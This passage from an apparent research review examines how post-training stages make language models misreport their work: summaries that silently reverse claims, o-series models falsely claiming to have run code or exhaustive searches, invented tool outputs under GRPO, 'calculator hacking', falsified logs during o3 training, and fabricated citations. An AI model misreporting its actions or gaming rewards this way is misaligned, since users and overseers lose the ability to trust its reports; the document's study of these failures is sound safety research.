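In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tracked a different kind of misreporting across the released Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints. They asked models to summarise a document in one sentence and checked whether the summary reported the document's main claim.

They built 940 pairs of documents, each describing the conclusion of a large scientific study. The two documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models tend to accept and the other made a conflicting claim, such as that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. A language model judged summaries of the documents. It counted a summary as faithful if the summary reported the claim at full strength, even with a clearly separate note of disagreement. Softening the claim, correcting it or refusing the task counted as unfaithful.

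The researchers' measure, the FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for acceptable claims minus the share for conflicting claims. It is zero if a model summarizes both kinds of claims equally faithfully. The table gives the gap in percentage points at each stage.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
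| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew sharply at DPO in all four models, and RLVR changed it only slightly. At every checkpoint in the table, more than 95% of the summaries of acceptable claims were faithful, so the models could do the task.

The unfaithful summaries also became harder to notice. On documents containing misinformation or social bias, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B silently reversed the claim in 6.2% of cases, and the DPO checkpoint did so in 46.9%. Softened claims, which a reader has some chance of spotting, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, silently reversed the claim about radiation, writing that the study had found "consistent evidence refuting the claim", although the prompt told it to report only what the document stated.

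Dividing one column of the table by another overstates DPO's share of the gap, because the DPO checkpoint inherits the gap from the SFT checkpoint. To separate the two stages, Zahraei and colleagues ran the Tülu 3 recipe themselves, starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. With the full data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added 12.1. When they removed the safety data from both stages, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added 11.5. DPO added somewhat more than SFT in both runs, but not several times as much. This calculation counts the whole gap after SFT as SFT's contribution, though some of it may already have been present in the base model, for which the researchers give no FaithGap.

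They did include a base model in a different test. For OLMo 3 7B, they sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final model, labelled them as faithful or unfaithful, and scored the same summaries at every checkpoint. The score was

*s*(*x*, *y*) = [log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y*)] / |*y*|

where *x* is the prompt with the document, *y* the summary and |*y*| its length. It measures how much the document raises the probability of the summary. On the misinformation and bias documents, the base model ranked faithful summaries above unfaithful ones more often than the final model did. The preference for faithful summaries dropped at DPO and recovered only partly afterwards. On the other documents, the final model preferred faithful summaries more strongly than the base model. So for this model, post-training damaged faithfulness on sensitive subjects but not in general.

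### What the preference data rewarded

Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the rejected answer. To examine this, they used the reward model released with Tülu 3 to score pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. The model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs about subjective questions and 78.6% of pairs about misinformation and bias, but in only 23.1% of pairs about false statements of ordinary fact. In that last group, it usually gave the higher score to the response that replaced the document's claim.

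These responses came from fixed templates. When the researchers used summaries written by models instead, the reward model showed no significant preference on the misinformation and bias documents. The researchers suggest that it rewarded the unfaithful summaries there for being fluent and well organised. The results are more consistent with a signal that weakly rewards faithfulness where the gap is largest than with one that consistently punishes faithfulness.

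Removing safety data lowered the gap on the misinformation and bias documents after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision a primary driver, but a drop of 7.5 points is modest support for that.

In another experiment, the researchers started from the released SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and reran DPO with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was always the chosen answer. The resulting gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO checkpoint under the same prompt, so DPO does not have to produce such a large gap. However, the new run used far fewer pairs than the original, and some of the difference may come from less preference training. The researchers also did not measure whether the model lost any safety or general ability.

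They say they cannot separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the preferences used in training. That would require training models from the same checkpoint on identical data with different algorithms. This matters less for the judge view than it might seem, because on that view the preferences are the cause, and any algorithm that optimises them should have a similar effect.

A larger problem is that the source document is in the prompt, so judges comparing two summaries could check them against it. The study therefore shows that misreporting can increase during preference training, but not that it increases because judges cannot see the work.

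A silently altered summary also differs from a false process report because the model doesn't claim to have run a check, search or program. It does misstate what the model read, and the session log can prove it wrong, as with an agent's misreported test result. The failure also requires the document to conflict with what the model accepts as true, whereas a model can falsely claim to have tested code it has no reason to dispute. Zahraei and colleagues did not test agents with tools. When they gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared (2 of 4,592 responses) and softened claims became the main failure. The high rates in the main experiment depend partly on documents that present false claims as confirmed science.

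### False claims of an exhaustive search

Halstead and Westover studied reports of work directly, in a blog post about OpenAI's reasoning models. They gave o3-mini a short program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another. They told the model to carry out every step exactly as written and then say whether it had skipped any. The correct answer is 1861 × 3407, but o3-mini consistently found no factors and often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In their most striking example, according to the summary of its reasoning, the model made a few quick checks, recognised that this broke the instructions, and decided to tell the user it had followed them.

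They attribute this to deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train these models to follow its written rules for behaviour. The developers first fine-tune a model on examples of reasoning about the rules. They then use reinforcement learning in which, unlike in RLVR, the reward comes from a judge. This judge is a reward model that scores the answer but does not see the chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer.

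A model that has reached an answer by a shortcut and has little time left can start again, admit the shortcut, or claim that it followed the instructions. The reward model cannot distinguish a false claim from real compliance, so it should score the claim highest if everything else is equal. If the answer is wrong, though, admitting the shortcut may reduce the penalty. Halstead and Westover conclude that a false claim benefits the model when the full procedure would probably have given the same answer as the shortcut.

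They supported this by changing the prompt, whose program included a comment implying that the number was prime. Without the comment, o3-mini still called the number prime in almost every case, but it claimed much less often to have done an exhaustive search. In their view, the comment had made the model more confident that the search would agree with its guess.

The argument also implies that more of this training will produce more false claims. To test this, they compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version. They report that OpenAI had trained o1-preview without the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. They sent each model about 30 copies of five prompts.

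| Prompt | o1-preview: admitted / false claim / neither | o1: admitted / false claim / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hint that the number is prime | 19 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| Strong hint, question reworded | 19 / 9 / 2 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| Weaker hint | 11 / 12 / 7 | 1 / 26 / 3 |
| No hint | 3 / 15 / 12 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| No hint, set answer format | 8 / 22 / 0 | 2 / 28 / 0 |
| Total | 60 / 61 / 30 | 3 / 123 / 24 |

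The "neither" group includes failed requests and answers that gave only a number. Among the remaining answers, o1-preview made a false claim in 61 of 121 cases (50%) and o1 in 123 of 126 (98%). The post gives overall rates of 6.7% and 27%, which do not match its table, but the rate is higher for o1 in both sets of figures.

These reports are unusually easy to check. The program tries divisors up to the square root of the number, about 2,518, so a correct run must find the divisor 1861. If a model calls the number prime and says it executed the program exactly, the report is false whatever its hidden reasoning contains. Halstead and Westover call such reports lies. They had some evidence of lying in o3-mini's reasoning summary, but the counts for o1 and o1-preview show only that the reports were false.

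The large difference between the models fits the prediction about training, but the same table does not support the explanation of the hint. The prompts with the weaker hint and with no hint were otherwise identical. Removing the hint increased false claims from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1. These increases are small, but they are the opposite of what the researchers saw in o3-mini.

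The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the blind reward model. Halstead and Westover acknowledge that o1 may have had additional training in other abilities, which could include rewards for correct results. They also consider whether the models misapplied OpenAI's rules. The rule against lying had the same rank as a user's request, so a later request could override it, and the models might have read a demand to try about 2,500 divisors by hand as an invitation to pretend. The prompts also asked for a statement about the steps, so the results provide little evidence of how often a model volunteers one. Researchers could test the blind reward model's effect by training two copies of an open model from the same checkpoint, one with a reward model that reads the reasoning and one with a reward model that does not.

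### How judges respond to assurances

The payoff argument assumes that assurances raise a judge's score, and there is evidence on both sides. Yang and colleagues cite several cases in which assurances raised scores. In one, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a tool or software environment would return, learned to insert assurances of success or repeat the grading criteria in its predicted outputs. This raised its scores from a judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. In another project, SALMON, an assistant began to end its answers by declaring them helpful or perfect, and its developers added a principle against judging its own performance.

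In the Qwen-AgentWorld case, the model predicted tool outputs that announced success, which resemble invented test logs. But predicting outputs was its task, and it did not tell a user that it had run anything. SALMON's assistant praised its own answers without describing any work. Both cases show that a model can learn in training to use phrases that a judge rewards.

Other judges do not accept a bare assurance in place of an answer. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The experimenters answered every question with the same persuasive text, which contained no information about the task. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons against GPT-4, although structured attacks on the judge did better.

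The AlpacaEval result is weaker evidence against the judge view than it first appears, because the test compared empty persuasion with real answers. A false process report usually comes with a real answer, and the payoff argument requires only that judges score that answer slightly higher than a similar one without the report. The test did not measure that difference. It also used fixed replies, whereas a model in training produces many variations and training reinforces those that score well.

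Yang and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure the bonus. An evaluator would see the same work with three reports, one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges too much. A good evaluator should give all three the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. Any extra task credit for the overstated report would be due to its wording alone.

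Their work also suggests how well a judge can catch false claims when it can see the record. They built a detector that reads an agent's report together with the preceding log. It flagged 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.24% of the faithful ones. With the bonus of 1 and penalty of 3 from the payoff example, a false claim would lose about 2.5 points on average, and a true one would still gain about 0.9. Even a simpler method, prompting the same underlying model to look for unfaithful claims in the report, caught 59.71%, well above the 25% detection rate at which a false claim gains nothing on average.

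These rates come from agents that were not trained against the detector. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against it might learn to evade it, as the model in Qwen-AgentWorld learned to exploit its judge with assurances.

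## The view that reinforcement learning on outcomes produces the claims

In outcome reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the result, not on how careful the answer seems. A false claim such as "I ran the code" is therefore neither rewarded for sounding thorough nor penalised for being false. On the view that this stage produces such claims, they spread because they appear in responses that earn the reward for other reasons.

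If this view is right, false reports should become more common during reinforcement learning. They should also become more common as the model's score on the training task rises, even though nobody reads the answers.

### Invented code runs in o3

Much of the interest in this view began when OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on a laptop. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version in April 2025 and reported the results in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Prerelease o3 Model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found 71 transcripts in which the model claimed to have used an external laptop, and in one conversation it said its machine was a "2021 MacBook Pro".

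To compare o3 with other models, they used automated investigators, which are language models that converse with the model under test and try to bring out a particular behaviour. They collected 400 zero-shot conversations per model, in which the investigator had no examples, and 500 few-shot conversations, in which it had some. For o3 they collected 2,000 few-shot conversations. The o-series models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason, were more likely than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to falsely claim they had used code.

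Chowdhury and colleagues warn against generalising from these results. An investigator that searches for false claims produces unusual conversations, so its success rate does not show how often ordinary users encounter such claims. The comparison is also between different models rather than checkpoints of the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in their pretraining data, example answers and preference training as well as in reinforcement learning, and o3 makes more claims overall, which gives it more chances to make a false one. The results are a good reason to suspect reinforcement learning, but they cannot separate its effect from those of the other stages.

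### How a right answer can reinforce an imagined tool

The Transluce researchers suggested several ways in which training for reasoning could lead models to invent code runs. One is that the training rewards guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing the right answer, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and admitting defeat scores nothing, so the model learns to answer every time. This leads to process reports indirectly. When a user later asks for something that requires a program, a model with this habit will still answer, and the most natural way to present the answer is as the program's output.

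Another suggestion is that imagining a tool helps the model reason, and training never punishes it for doing so. The arithmetic of a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows how this could work. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, give the resulting "advantage" of attempt *i* as

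*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* the group's mean reward and *s* its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a frozen earlier copy.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, all beginning in the same way. In four of them, it writes a short program and invents the output instead of running it. Three of these reach the right answer, perhaps because writing the program broke the calculation into steps. In the other four, it writes no program, and only one attempt is right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts with invented output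 and −2 for the others, so training makes the model more likely to invent output.

If the invented run made no difference to the answer, both sums would be zero on average, and the algorithm would not make such runs more common. A sentence such as "all tests pass" at the end of a coding agent's report comes after the work, so it cannot change whether the code is right. Outcome rewards would make such sentences more common only if a habit learned while solving the problem spread to the model's later description of the solution.

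The invented outputs that Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3 do not fit this mechanism well. Inventing outputs lowered the model's accuracy in tests, and if it also did so during RLVR, the reward should have discouraged it. In that case, the habit apparently had another source and persisted through reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning that the model can no longer see

Chowdhury and colleagues' third suggestion is that o-series models may make up past actions because they lose access to their earlier reasoning. These models write a long chain of thought before each reply, and the surrounding software deletes it from the context before the next turn. If a user then asks how the model got a number, the context contains the number and the question but not the reasoning. The honest reply would be that the reasoning is no longer available. A model that has learned always to answer may instead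 invent a plausible method, such as running a program.

This suggestion fits the difference between OpenAI's two families of models, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no hidden reasoning to lose. It explains false claims in a model's first reply less well, because the reasoning is still in the context at that point. It also does not explain why the model fails to state that its earlier work is missing from its context, which depends on what training taught it to do when information is missing.

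Comparing checkpoints could mislead researchers if earlier reasoning is deleted before the follow-up questions. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning may write most of its working in the visible answer, which it can consult later. The final model may do the same work in reasoning that is then deleted, so its answers to follow-up questions would be false more often even if its tendency to invent had not changed. Researchers could test for this by asking the same checkpoint the same follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning kept and with it deleted.

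### Tool hallucination during training

Yin and colleagues tested the outcome view's main prediction on checkpoints of one model, saved every 100 training steps. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained as an assistant, and trained it further with GRPO. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic collection in which each task includes the tools needed to solve it. Software executed the model's tool calls and returned the results, and the reward depended only on the outcome.

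They then gave each checkpoint requests that it could not fulfil. They selected 296 tools and had GPT-4o write requests that required them. Annotators removed any request that a model could answer from its own knowledge, even partly. In one version of the test, the user named the tool but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had one irrelevant "distractor" tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The researchers call it "tool hallucination" when a model invents a missing tool or misuses an irrelevant one.

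Even the starting model sometimes made clearly false claims about what it had done. When asked to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address, which was not available, it gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, and said it had found this after "using the tool".

As training went on, the reward on SynTool and the rate of tool hallucination both rose. Without tools, the rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% of the 296 requests. With a distractor, it rose from 54.7% to 100%. The table also includes a control and two attempted remedies.

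| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tools (%) | Hallucination, distractor (%) | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| GRPO with reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

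This is much better evidence than the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o. The first and third rows are results for the same model before and after a known course of reinforcement learning, so differences in pretraining or example answers cannot explain the change.

However, tool hallucination is a broader category than false process reports. DeepSeek-R1, the language model that judged the answers, was told to count any answer that used the missing tool, said the tool existed, tried to create one or answered the question directly. A call to a missing tool, which would return an error in a real product, becomes a false report only if the model then claims a result. SynTool had rewarded the model for successful tool use, so some of the increase may consist of attempted calls, which the published rates do not separate from claims of completed work.

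The distractor test also used a prompt that encouraged tool use, with an instruction to "conduct function calling to get the information or perform the actions if needed". A model that follows this instruction too eagerly will fail the test. The test without tools used only the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so its increase of 55.4 points is more informative.

### Whether reasoning or reward causes the increase

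A model that has practised calling tools for hundreds of steps might call them everywhere. To test whether this fully explained the tool hallucination, Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Its accuracy on mathematics rose, and so did its tool hallucination in both tests. They published this result as curves without the final rates, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

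The researchers conclude that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. Alternatively, the model might learn to always produce an answer, whether or not it reasons in writing. Every problem in GSM8K and SynTool has an answer, so a model that says it cannot help never earns a reward.

In the run shown in the second row of the table, the model trained on the same SynTool tasks with the same reward, but it called tools without writing any reasoning first. Hallucination without tools rose by only 6.6 points, compared with 55.4 in the run with reasoning. Solvable tasks alone therefore did not produce the large increase. Yin and colleagues attribute most of it to the reasoning step.

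But the two runs also differed in how much the model learned. The reward rose by 0.06 without reasoning and by 0.23 with it. For each 0.01 of added reward, hallucination without tools rose by about 1.1 points in the first run and 2.4 in the second. The run with reasoning still looks worse, but by much less than the total rises of 6.6 and 55.4 points suggest. There is no reason to expect hallucination to rise in proportion to reward, so a better test would compare checkpoints from the two runs with the same reward.

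Yin and colleagues also checked whether the training had simply made the model worse at following instructions. Its score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which are small losses compared with the increase in hallucination. Its score on a test of calling tools over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so a developer who measured only these abilities would have thought the training had gone well.

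Next, they compared existing models with versions built for reasoning. The reasoning version had the higher rate in every pair.

| Model | How the reasoning version differs | No tools (%) | Distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
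| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | Separate reasoning model | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (2507) | Separate reasoning model | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek 671B | R1 instead of V3 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 1T | Separate reasoning model | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

Yin and colleagues take the consistency across these pairs as evidence that better reasoning brings more hallucination, however a developer improves the reasoning. But the pairs are evidence about different stages of training. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, so it is a form of SFT. The distilled models' high rates suggest that a model can acquire the tendency by imitation, without being trained on outcome rewards itself. The tendency may have started in R1's reinforcement learning, but R1's rate without tools was only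 17.6%, far below the rates of its two distilled models.

In the two pairs with a reasoning switch, both versions use the same weights, so training cannot explain the difference between them. In the test without tools, switching reasoning on added about four hallucinated answers out of 296 for the 8B model and 11 for the 32B model. With a distractor, it added about 61 for the 8B model. Writing out reasoning can therefore increase hallucination by itself, though the size of the increase varies greatly. Starting rates also differ greatly between model families. Without tools, Qwen2.5 7B hallucinated in 34.8% of cases before any of the added training, while Kimi K2's reasoning version did so in 4.4%. Reinforcement learning for reasoning evidently does not always lead to a hallucination rate of 90%.

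### What changed inside the model and what reduced the problem

To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues compared the internal activity of the model trained on mathematics with that of the original model, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. On mathematics problems, similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer. On requests for missing tools, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They suggest that training preserved what the model needed for mathematics and disturbed how it handled tools.

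Their results for the model trained on SynTool complicate this explanation. Tool hallucination rose sharply in this model, but its internal activity did not change much more on tool tasks than on mathematics. Similarity in the early layers fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 on both. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not give a complete causal account.

They also tried two remedies on the SynTool model. One was an instruction in the prompt not to use any tool the prompt did not provide, which lowered hallucination without tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Sethi and Kenzhebayev's requirement that the model first state whether retrieval had succeeded had a far larger effect. A required statement may be harder to ignore than a general prohibition, though the two studies used different models and tests.

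The other remedy was DPO on pairs of answers. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer acknowledged this and the rejected one fabricated the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it and the rejected one was a refusal. The hallucination rate without tools fell to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%. The SynTool reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, erasing almost half of the gain from GRPO.

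Yin and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, but one set of preference pairs cannot establish that. They did not change the outcome reward, for example by including tasks with missing tools and rewarding the model for saying the tools were missing. Preference training reduced the behaviour when its pairs favoured honest answers, and this result is more useful for comparing the stages. A judge who knows which tools were available can counteract some of what an outcome reward has encouraged.

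### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found a related behaviour in ordinary use of ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models.

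In calculator hacking, unlike in o3's invented code runs, the model really does use a tool. A log that recorded only whether the model had opened the browser would seem to support the claim of a search, so the log also has to include what the model typed into the browser. This resembles the linter case described by Yang and colleagues, where a real check did not establish what the agent said it had.

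A fault in the reward could produce this. For example, a developer who wants a model to look things up might add a small bonus to the reward whenever the model uses the browser. If the program that awards the bonus doesn't check what the browser was used for, typing in a sum earns as much as a real search, with less effort and less risk of finding confusing pages. The model should then learn to make the easiest call that earns the bonus.

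Williams and colleagues do not identify the cause of calculator hacking, so their paper does not establish that a fault in the reward produced it. If a developer did trace it to such a fault, that would be much stronger evidence than any comparison of finished models. Between two releases, a developer may change the data, the reward and the software together, and any of these could be responsible for a new behaviour. With a known fault in the reward, the developer has one specific cause to test and can predict that the model will do whatever the faulty rule rewards. The developer can then repair the rule, train again from the same checkpoint and see whether the behaviour disappears.

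Even then, the fault would explain the pointless browser call better than the pretence of a search, because a bonus for opening the browser does not depend on how the model describes what it did there. The pretence would need another cause, such as example answers in which a browser call always comes before a report of search results, or a judge who rewards answers that seem well researched.

### Rates that OpenAI has published

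OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1 and slightly less than GPT-5. Automated monitors made this estimate by reading the chain of thought in a large sample of conversations from before the full release. The 1.6% includes made-up facts and answers that sound more certain than the reasoning behind them, as well as false claims about tools, so the rate of false claims about work done must be lower.

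OpenAI also tested the model on tasks that it could not complete honestly. The testers removed the images from questions about charts, made every browser call return an error, and set impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.2 at first made up answers about the missing images more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of admitting the problem. Outcome rewards often need answers in a format that a program can check, which may leave no place to say that the work was impossible. Such training could teach a model to answer anyway, though OpenAI does not draw this connection.

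Williams and colleagues give separate rates for different kinds of false claim. They sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, about 200,000 for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. A GPT-5 model with access to the reasoning labelled one reply in each. They also forecast GPT-5.4's rates by having it write the next reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

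| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates tool outputs or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims first-hand experience, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

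The second row most closely matches false process reports about tools, and its rate roughly tripled, to about one reply in 480. In the forecast, GPT-5.4 misreported tools at nearly the same rate when it answered conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, so a change in what users asked for probably doesn't explain the increase. The difference lies mostly in the model, or in how the researchers ran it. False claims of completed work barely changed and false claims of background work fell by about half, so a single overall rate of deception would hide these opposite changes.

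The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the production system, not to changes in the conversations. How often GPT-5.4 showed this behaviour depended heavily on the software and tools around it, whatever in training caused the tendency. Testing a series of checkpoints in a simplified environment could miss such a behaviour almost entirely.

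Rates this low are also sensitive to labelling errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand would add about 100 to every figure in the table. The graders also rely on the model's reasoning to determine what it did and intended. In its system card for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that the model has more control over what it writes there. A lower measured rate in such a model could mean that it makes fewer false claims or that the grader can detect fewer of them.

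All these figures describe finished models. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), an OpenAI post mainly about how models reason about being graded, reports rare figures from within o3's training. In one test, the model records measurements, some of which exceed a permitted limit. The prompt strongly pushes the model towards a goal, and the test checks whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. Late in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to increase o3's capabilities, before any safety training, the model falsified the log in 95.2% of runs. The deployed model did so in 0.7%.

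A false log entry is close to a false process report, since it misstates what the model measured. But 95.2% is the rate near the end of that stage, and the post gives no matching figure for its start. In many of the related tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose during the stage or stayed about as high as before. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught o3 to falsify logs, or may only have failed to stop it. OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, remained very rare in the training environments during the stage. This makes it less likely that the model falsified logs because similar tricks had been rewarded. The later fall to 0.7% is clearer evidence about the stages, because it shows that training after the capability stage can remove nearly all of one kind of false record, at least in the situation tested.

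## Do base models fabricate less, or only report less?

The three views predict different changes in false process reports from one checkpoint to the next, and the base model is the natural starting point for measuring those changes. But a base model may make few false reports only because it makes few reports of any kind. For example, if it rarely mentions testing, it has few opportunities to falsely claim that it tested something.

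### One rate, two factors

The share of answers that contain a false process report is the product of two quantities:

P(false report) = P(report) × P(false | report)

The number of false reports depends on how often the model reports work and how often those reports are false. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions and reports a check in 10 answers, and 8 of those reports are false. After post-training, it reports a check in 800 answers, and 400 of those reports are false. The share of answers containing a false report has risen from 0.8% to 40%, even though the share of reports that are false has fallen from 80% to 50%. A study of checkpoints therefore needs to measure both rates at every stage.

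A study also has to define what counts as a report. "I have not run this code" is a process report, and it is often true. If a study counts only claims of completed work, a model that writes that it could not run a program gets the same score as one that writes nothing about running it.

### Fabricated citations as a test case

The most detailed evidence comes from citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tracked invented references across the checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, from base model to final release.

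A citation resembles a process report because it implies that the author consulted the source. No one can have consulted an invented source, but the models in this study had no search tool, so they did not consult the real works they cited either. If a model had written "I read this paper", the claim would have been false even for a paper that exists, while Naboulsi would have counted the citation as real. An invented citation is also easier to expose than a false claim of having run a program, because a reader can check it in a library database without a session log.

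Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, 300 each on American federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, a third concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third have no correct citation because the work does not exist. He publicly registered his hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. The first prompt contained only the question, the second asked for at least two academic citations, the third said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the fourth did not mention sources but asked for at least three detailed paragraphs.

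*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which fabricated references often combined real authors' names with invented titles, so searching for the name alone would not expose them. Naboulsi's software looked up 40,840 citations in five databases, and a language model with web search checked those the databases had not confirmed. A real work with the wrong year counted as real, but a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated. Naboulsi found that the databases had also confirmed some false citations, so he had the language model re-examine 6,852 citations. He published results with and without this correction, and the figures below include it unless stated otherwise.

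An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer with no citations counted as not fabricated. In a blind check of 150 citations, the procedure flagged 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled all 150 himself, so nobody has measured whether a second person would agree. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the large differences between checkpoints.

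### How much of the rise comes from citing more

Using a statistical model, Naboulsi estimates that fabrication on questions about real but little-cited works rose from 4.8% of answers at the base stage to 56.7% at the final stage. The table shows the observed rates for all questions and prompts combined. Its last column shows answers with a fabricated citation as a share of answers with any citation.

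| Checkpoint | Answers with a citation (%) | Answers with a fabricated citation (%) | Fabricated share of citing answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 5.3 | 3.3 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 13B, SFT | 54.9 | 34.1 | 62 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DPO | 76.1 | 49.4 | 64 |
| OLMo 2 13B, final | 76.3 | 48.9 | 63 |
| Tülu 3 8B, base | 21.3 | 9.4 | 44 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 61.5 | 35.6 | 57 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 79.8 | 51.1 | 63 |
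| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.3 | 52.8 | 65 |
| Tülu 3 70B, base | 18.7 | 9.0 | 48 |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 66.6 | 28.5 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 84.1 | 40.7 | 48 |
| Tülu 3 70B, final | 84.2 | 40.7 | 48 |

The OLMo 2 base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so it could have fabricated citations in at most 5.3%. Among answers that cited something, the base model fabricated about as often as the final model. From the first checkpoint to the last, answers with fabricated citations became about 15 times as common and answers with any citation about 14 times as common, so almost all of the increase in fabrication came from citing more often. The same is true of Tülu 3 70B, where both rates rose about 4.5-fold.

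In Tülu 3 8B, the fabricated share of citing answers also rose, from 44% to 65%. Longer lists of references account for some of this. The average citing answer contained 1.24 citations at the base stage and 1.75 at the end, and a single invented one is enough to count. If an answer has *n* citations and each is invented independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one invention is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

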